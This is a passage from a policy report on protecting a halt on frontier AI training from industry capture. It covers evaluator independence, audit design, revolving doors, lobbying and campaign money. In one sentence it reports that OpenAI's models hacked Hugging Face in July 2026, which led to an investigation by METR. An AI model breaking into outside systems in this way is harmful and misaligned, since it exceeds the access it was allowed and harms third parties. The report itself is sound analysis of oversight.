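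Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had no obvious tie to a frontier developer, but he resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, became acting director, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had meanwhile renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

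According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the critics are right.

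The president has asked his science council for a report on AI's risks, but most of the council's first members have a stake in the technology. The government is therefore relying on advisers with conflicts of interest while its own testing centre has no permanent head. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If a halt cost a developer $50 million a day, a hypothetical figure, the company would lose $10 million in less than five hours.

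Developers are hiring former officials. OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Anthropic's new head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked in the Obama White House and co-led a 2025 study that informed legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic has also appointed former Republican senator Roy Blunt and former CIA deputy director David Cohen to an advisory council. These hires may bring the companies knowledge of government, but they also mean that officials working on a halt would often deal with former colleagues.

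### Outside-funded staff in the Biden White House

A government can also borrow experts from universities and research groups, which raises the question of who funds those institutions. The best-known dispute concerns the appointments of Jason Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced these appointments through government records. Matheny, who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists while their home institutions keep paying them.

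Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received almost all of its funding, $97 million, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan then helped to design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that borrowing staff in this way raised "reasonable concerns" that they were serving their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

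Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. The Examiner contacted Matheny through the RAND Corporation, which he now runs, and printed no reply. It also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared view doesn't show that the donor dictated it.

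The evidence for Cruz's stronger claim is thin. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid it. Anthropic was a new company in 2021, and its letter about chips came years after Buchanan started work. But borrowed staff usually expect to return to their home institution, whose largest donor may have an interest in what they decide. Moskovitz later moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally from that stake, but a charity that holds the shares has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anyone borrowed for work on a halt should therefore declare their institution's main funders and what those funders own.

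### When the industry pays for the research

The best evidence on funded research comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of drug and device studies by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers making such comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 out of 100 studies without company sponsors had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

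The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard quality checks, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). The bias must therefore come largely from things those checks miss, such as the choice of question, the comparison treatment or the decision to publish. Companies may also prefer to sponsor treatments that are likely to work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias.

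It can't easily explain what Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found in trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug in 90% of the 33 company-sponsored trials. Their paper was titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Each company could get the result it wanted without inventing data, by choosing convenient doses or measures. An AI developer could do much the same by choosing which attacks to try on its safeguards.

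AI depends on industry even more than medicine does. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

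An independent researcher who wants to study a frontier model therefore usually needs a company's permission, and often its computing credits. This gives companies influence over research they don't fund, because a researcher who expects to need access again has a reason to avoid topics that would annoy the people who grant it.

No reliable figure seems to exist for industry's share of AI safety funding, but individual funds give some idea. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth, of the £27 million available to the UK government's Alignment Project in early 2026. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million with several philanthropists. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, so charitable money is not always independent of industry. Charitable funding can also be biased towards keeping a halt, since some of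 the donors are deeply worried about AI and might prefer research that justifies one.

Drug trials are only a rough guide to how this affects the findings. A safety researcher at a developer may become famous for exposing a flaw in its models, and companies sometimes publish embarrassing results. The panel's staff should still record who paid for each study, who supplied the model and whether the sponsor could delay publication. They should also ask each developer for a list of the studies it has funded or run, including unpublished ones. In the example of the 40 studies, that list would have included the 15 missing ones.

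### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is a cooling-off period, which bars former officials from certain work for a set time after they leave office. The details of the ban matter more than its length. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before the agency for a year after he joined a law firm, but could still give his new colleagues "behind-the-scenes" advice. A ban for staff who worked on a halt should cover advice too, and it should last at least until the panel makes its final decision, because their connections are worth most before then.

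Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for a wide ban, because it could deter talented people from joining, and the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder. Paying people during the ban would help. Paying 40 staff $250,000 each for a year in which they couldn't work for an interested company would cost $10 million. That would double CAISI's present budget, but it is a fifth of what the developer in the invented example loses in a day.

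Higher pay would make people less eager to leave in the first place. Paying 20 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Legislators may balk at paying an engineer more than a cabinet secretary, and no public salary will match shares in a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. Higher pay would probably make the most difference to people who already want to work in government but can't afford to.

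Borrowing staff looks cheaper than either, and the SEC study is somewhat reassuring about where officials come from. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. But a secondee, on temporary loan from an employer, also has a job to go back to. An engineer on loan from a developer knows who will decide his next promotion, whereas a patent examiner could only guess who might hire her. Secondees from universities or public laboratories are a better choice for drafting recommendations. Those from developers can explain how a system works, for a fixed term of perhaps six months, without seeing competitors' secrets or writing the advice to the panel.

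Public computing power costs far more. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025, cost the British government £225 million. It is too small to train a model that matches the leading developers', but it can run a great many tests, and researchers who use it don't have to ask a company for credits. They would still need access to the models, so the exit rule should also require developers to grant access to researchers the developers didn't choose. Renting computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be quicker than building a machine, but each of those companies has a stake in the halt.

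The remaining option is to keep the industry's money but not let it choose the researchers. A levy of 0.1% on a company with revenue of $65 billion would raise $65 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget. In 2025 Britain replaced the gambling industry's voluntary donations with a compulsory levy and gave a fifth of the proceeds to its public research funder. In America, the government and vehicle makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980. Industry groups had attacked two studies linking fine-particle pollution to early deaths, and the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the studies' findings.

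If a levy on developers' revenue financed the research fund, a halt that halved their sales would also halve the fund's income, and the people it pays would have a reason to want the halt to end. Collecting the money in advance, and holding enough to cover several years of grants, would remove most of that incentive. It would also stop a developer from threatening the fund with lower payments just before the panel votes.

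## Separating those who test from those who decide

A panel with secure funding and unconflicted staff can still base its vote on distorted test results. An evaluator (a person or body that tests a model or its safeguards and reports the findings) can have a reason to distort the findings, and so can the decision-maker. Separating the two roles makes distortion harder.

Decision-makers may want findings that support a choice they have already made. In May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the US Interior Department published a safety report recommending a six-month moratorium on deep-water drilling. Outside engineers had reviewed the report's technical recommendations. Edits at the White House placed the sentence about their review right after the moratorium, which made it look as if they had endorsed that too. Several of the engineers objected publicly, and the department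 apologised. This distortion favoured a halt, but a government in a hurry to lift one could edit a summary in the same way.

An evaluator may want to please a developer to keep its fees or its access. Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last five more years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, writing it costs the firm $3 million on average. A nonprofit that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Either evaluator can please the developer without lying, by trying milder attacks or stopping the tests a week early.

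### Five choices about the evaluator

The exit rule should specify who appoints the evaluator, who pays, who owns the report, who may publish it, and whether the decision-maker must respond to it.

A developer that appoints its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, and an official who makes the appointment can choose one likely to support ending or continuing the halt, whichever the official prefers. It is better to draw the evaluator from a list that someone else approved before the halt. The fee should come from a common fund, such as the levy on developers, and the parties should fix it before testing starts so that it can't depend on the result.

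Under an ordinary consulting contract, the client often owns the report and can withhold it. For these tests, the evaluator should own the report, and the developer should get perhaps ten days to correct errors and request the removal of details that would help an attacker. If the two disagree about a deletion, a third party should decide, and the panel should still see the full text. The evaluator should then publish the report on a date set in advance, whatever the panel thinks of the findings.

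The tests themselves should also be public as far as security allows. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There may be good reasons to hide the details of a cyberattack test, but outsiders can't interpret a pass without knowing roughly what the model had to do.

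Finally, the decision-maker should have to answer each adverse finding in writing before it votes. It can disagree, but it has to say why.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay testers comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which since 1996 has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to both the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one would usually have cost much more, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

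Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly selected half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
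3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges test factories under the old system. For fine particles in boiler smoke, the auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut that rate to roughly 5%.

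Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The reform therefore probably did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off power when a factory slightly exceeded the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

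Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they introduced it for every auditor in the reformed group at once. They followed the system for only two years and warn that re-checkers and auditors might eventually collude.

### What changes when there are few evaluators

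Paying evaluators centrally and re-checking their results should work for AI as well. If an evaluator misreports five results and a second team repeats a random fifth of all the tests, there is a 67% chance that the team repeats at least one of the five. With ten misreported results, the chance is 89%.

Random assignment is a much weaker safeguard in AI because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If there are three evaluators, a developer can cultivate all of them before it knows which one it will get. Each evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this learning is expensive, so it would make sense to assign one evaluator to a developer for the whole halt and use another for the re-checks.

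The accuracy bonus could even do harm in AI testing. Competent people trying to break a safeguard may find different flaws, unlike people measuring the same smoke, who should get similar numbers. Under the Gujarat formula, an evaluator who found a dangerous flaw that the re-checkers missed would look inaccurate and earn less. A bonus for AI evaluators should instead reward flaws that the re-checkers can reproduce once they know about them, and pay more for more serious ones.

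The colleges could take their own samples at the factory, but an AI evaluator depends on the developer for the model, and the developer might supply a version with stronger safeguards than the one it plans to release. The exit rule should therefore legally require developers to give evaluators access, and the re-checks should continue on the version customers use once the first stage of lifting begins.

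### Moving the investigators out of the department

When the US National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967, it was part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration. The board's investigators often had to judge decisions by another part of their own department. A law that took effect in 1975 removed the board from the department, on the grounds that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

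The board can recommend safety changes but can't order them. In June 1972, while the board was still part of the Transportation Department, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door within weeks. The head of the FAA could have issued a binding order but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 a similar door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Independence alone would not have prevented the crash, because the investigators had already found the fault while inside the department. The law now also requires the Transportation Secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any.

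Even this separation has limits. In May 2025 President Trump removed one of the board's Democratic members, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and policed their safety. Stricter safety rules could therefore reduce the revenue it was supposed to collect. The Interior Department's inspector general also found that one of the agency's inspectors had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

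In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. The revenue office split off that October, but leasing and safety stayed together for another year. So when Salazar lifted the drilling moratorium in October 2010, the bureau advising him on safety was still responsible for leasing. Separation can protect a decision to resume only if it is completed before the decision is made.

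All three new bodies also remained under the Interior Secretary. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted a safety agency with stronger protection from politics, including a director with a fixed term. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Splitting an agency removes a conflict between its duties, but the new safety body still needs enough engineers to do its work.

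### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials assessing the plane didn't know.

The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, who did the work on the agency's behalf but depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. The agency has long relied on such arrangements because it lacks the staff to check everything itself and because manufacturers know their planes best. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later made public, 39% of the responding employees with these duties said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting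 it.

Before clearing the plane, the FAA took back some of this work. It required Boeing to limit how often the software could activate, make it compare two sensors, and ensure that pilots could overpower it. Pilots had to train in a simulator. Regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil helped evaluate the training, and the FAA published its proposed requirements for comment. It also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and began returning part of that job only in September 2025.

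Boeing pushed for a faster schedule. In December 2019 the FAA said that the company's timetable was unrealistic and that its public statements could give the impression that it was trying to force the agency to act sooner. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, and the European regulator finished its own review two months later. The process was slow and expensive, but nobody could reasonably say that Boeing had set the date.

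The tests during the grounding were still open to dispute. In December 2020 a Senate committee's staff reported a whistleblower's claim that Boeing employees had coached FAA test pilots before a simulator session that measured how quickly the pilots reacted to a failure. The FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations, and it stood by its review. A rule that kept company staff out of such sessions would have prevented the argument. For AI, developers could run routine tests, but only the evaluator should run the tests that the exit conditions depend on.

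Congress tightened delegated certification that same month. The new law gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf, and created penalties for pressuring them. It also set a deadline of December 27, 2022, after which any newly certified airliner would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Boeing lobbied for an exemption, and its chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might have to cancel the larger version.

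Congress waived the deadline in a spending bill, over objections from families of crash victims. Boeing had a serious safety argument, since different alerts might confuse pilots who switch between versions of a plane. In return, Congress required two other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The waiver is therefore a doubtful example of capture, but it shows how a condition weakens when its deadline falls years after a halt ends. By then the company has orders and jobs to protect, and fewer people are paying attention. Any condition that matters for an AI model should apply before the halt ends.

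### The testing centre inside the Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so during the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models the Commerce Secretary was in charge of both the government's evaluator and the decision. The department is also responsible for promoting American business. This doesn't mean anyone altered a finding, but a director who expected to displease the secretary would have had little protection.

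CAISI also depends on the companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials said they had renegotiated partnerships dating from the Biden administration, The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported. The agreements give the centre access it might not otherwise have. But a company that can negotiate how its models are tested has some power over the centre, which has a reason to stay on good terms with the company before the next renegotiation.

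The administration's plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House would bring the testers even closer to the people who decide. Congress could instead make the centre a separate agency like the transportation board, with its own budget and a legal right to publish. If that takes too long, Congress could at least give the director a fixed term and require the centre to send its findings to Congress and the Commerce Secretary on the same day.

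### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

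In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The companies' independent board committees "will aim to" meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

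On the choices that mattered in Gujarat, the Accord is closer to the old system than to the reform:

| | Old Gujarat audits | Reformed Gujarat audits | US transportation board | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The factory | Researchers, at random | The president and Senate | The AI company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Congress | The AI company |
| Who gets the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The public | A committee of the company's board |
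| Who has to respond | Nobody, though the regulator can impose penalties | Nobody, though the regulator can impose penalties | The Transportation Secretary | The board committee |

Even under the old system in Gujarat, the regulator received a copy of each report, but Mascellino mentions no similar requirement under the Accord. An external audit could still be useful, because directors may learn of problems that managers would rather not mention, and a large company has more reputation to lose than a small textile factory. But a panel deciding whether to end a halt shouldn't treat a favourable report from one of these auditors as independent evidence.

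The arrangement would be fairly easy to improve. If each of the six companies paid $5 million a year into a common fund, an outside body could use the $30 million to assign auditors, pay for re-checks and send every report to the government. The companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, so they would find it awkward to argue that they must also choose the auditor.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

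An evaluator also relies on employees who will tell it where to look. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

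OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three researchers wrote in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared the company's communications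 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could describe the same messages, if OpenAI thought the messages revealed too much and the researchers thought sending them was part of the job. A company needs to protect some information. But other employees don't know which disclosures OpenAI objected to, so the cautious ones may now tell an evaluator less, even if the firings were justified.

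During a halt, one conversation between an employee and the evaluator could delay a resumption worth billions of dollars. The exit rule should therefore list what employees may share with the evaluator, who would have a duty of confidentiality. If a company wants to dismiss someone over contact with the evaluator, an outside reviewer should read the messages first. This review would also protect the company by helping it show that it had acted for a legitimate reason.

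### The case against separation

Separating testers from deciders can lose knowledge. The person who ran a test knows which result surprised her and which one she would repeat given more time, but little of that survives in a report. Developers know even more about their own models. The transportation board therefore invites manufacturers to help its investigators gather facts but keeps them out of the analysis. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, warned in a study of the board published around 2000 that this still gave companies facing lawsuits a chance to influence an investigation. The board's approach is a reasonable compromise for AI, provided the evaluator also answers the panel's questions in person and publishes a transcript.

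Re-checks also take time. If they added three weeks to a halt that costs a developer $50 million a day, the developer would lose another $1.05 billion. Most of that delay is avoidable, because a second team can start repeating tests while the first is still working, as the colleges did in Gujarat. But an understaffed evaluator will be slow even with good planning, and a deadline can then make its testing meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish in time, which would give them a reason to want it understaffed, as under the 30-day rule in MIRI's early treaty draft. If a test is unfinished, the halt should stay in place, and extra money should be available to finish the test.

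The hardest objection is that nobody may have to act on the findings. CAISI couldn't block a release under that framework either, and the DC-10 investigators had no power to ground the plane. Giving the evaluator a veto would solve this, but it would also make it a decision-maker, and lobbyists would turn to it. A better rule is that a failed test leaves its exit condition unmet. The panel could then either wait for the developer to fix the problem and pass a new test, or openly change the condition, which would take the same seven votes out of nine as ending the halt.

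## Handling lobbying and campaign money while the halt lasts

A developer that fails a required safety test can fix its model and try again, or it can press Congress or the White House to change the requirement. Choosing the panel and the evaluators carefully does not prevent that pressure, so the halt needs its own rules on lobbying and political money.

### How much AI companies spend on lobbying

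OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government 2026, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*). More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, according to a Public Citizen count (Moore 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*).

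These sums are tiny compared with what a halt could cost a developer, so a designer should expect companies to spend much more during a halt than they do now.

Anthropic's lobbying around the June 2026 controls on its models may be a poor guide to how companies would lobby during a halt. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reports that Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought it natural for Anthropic to spend mainly on export controls and safety standards after having to switch off two models. But the controls began on June 12, less than three weeks before the quarter ended, so Anthropic had probably spent much of that money before then. Anthropic had also urged the government in 2025 to keep its limits on chip exports to China, so a filing that lists "export controls" doesn't show whether the company was asking officials to restrict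 other companies' chips or to lift the controls on its own models.

Groups that might argue for keeping a halt have far less to spend than industry. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that civil society groups lobbying on AI and national security typically spend in the low six figures a year, while large defence firms can spend millions.

### What the election money bought

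AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Others were "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The Campaign Legal Center wants tighter campaign finance laws, and its total combines donors who disagree about regulation.

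Much of the money was not spent on races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, still had more than $20 million in the bank. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network, but barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections.

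| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
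| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's backers argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge, a version of the race argument that Stan (2026) described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. By Gage's count, groups that wanted tighter rules spent $44.4 million on the elections, while the network that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong, at least about the elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

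The results are weaker evidence about the power of money than either side would like. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing. Public First's money seemed to work for one party and fail for the other, which suggests the same difficulty.

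A political group can also improve its record by choosing easy races. The cryptocurrency industry's main network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An impressive record still helps a lobbyist, because a legislator who believes it may change a vote before the group spends anything against him.

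The most expensive AI contest was the June primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier candidate, but it showed every other legislator that writing an AI law might draw millions of dollars in campaign spending against them.

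That threat probably weakened in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted that members of Congress would fear the industry's groups less. Leading the Future had also reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But its donors could quickly give more if a halt on training threatened their investments, and the network says it is preparing for 2028.

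### Does money change decisions?

The largest study of lobbying in Washington found that money was a poor predictor of who won. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 randomly chosen issues from 1999 to 2002. They went through 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*. Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, while existing policy had a very large advantage.

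The study doesn't prove that the money is harmless, though a developer's lobbyist could cite it that way. Both sides of an issue often had plenty of money, as a review by the Progressive Policy Institute pointed out, so the sums may have cancelled out. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the finding with other research by arguing that total spending matters little but the positions of a few dominant groups matter a lot. A wealthy rival might pay to keep a halt on one company in place, but most of the wealthy groups would want a general halt on training lifted, and nothing would cancel their spending.

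Donations can also help people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were donors and which were told only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available at 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations, compared with 2.4% of the others.

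Because the assignment was random and chance is an unlikely explanation, the word "donor" probably caused the difference. However, the percentages rest on only about a dozen meetings. The experiment also ended at the meeting, so it can't show that donors gained more from it than other visitors would have.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in 2006 for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. In their model, a legislator has limited time and staff to spread across many issues. A lobbyist provides research, draft amendments and counts of likely votes, which let the legislator do more on one of those issues with the same time and staff. Lobbying therefore gives an ally free labour and doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

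Suppose one senator wants to lift a halt and another wants to keep it, and each has an aide who can spend ten hours a week on the subject. If a developer lends the first senator the equivalent of four full-time analysts, that office will have 170 hours a week for the subject, while the other still has ten. The first office will write more of the amendments and be better prepared to answer objections. Voting records would not show this effect, because both senators would vote as they would have without the extra help.

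The three findings are broadly consistent. Money seldom changes a determined opponent's mind, but it gets the donor a meeting and makes existing supporters more effective. A designer should therefore worry less about bribery than about who has access to decision-makers and who does the drafting.

### What a halt does to the advantage of existing policy

Before a halt begins, developers are free to train, and the difficulty of changing federal policy protects that freedom. Once a halt with no end date is in force, developers have to change policy to resume training. If Baumgartner's results applied directly, most of their campaigns to lift it would fail. A halt that expires on a set date would give developers the advantage again.

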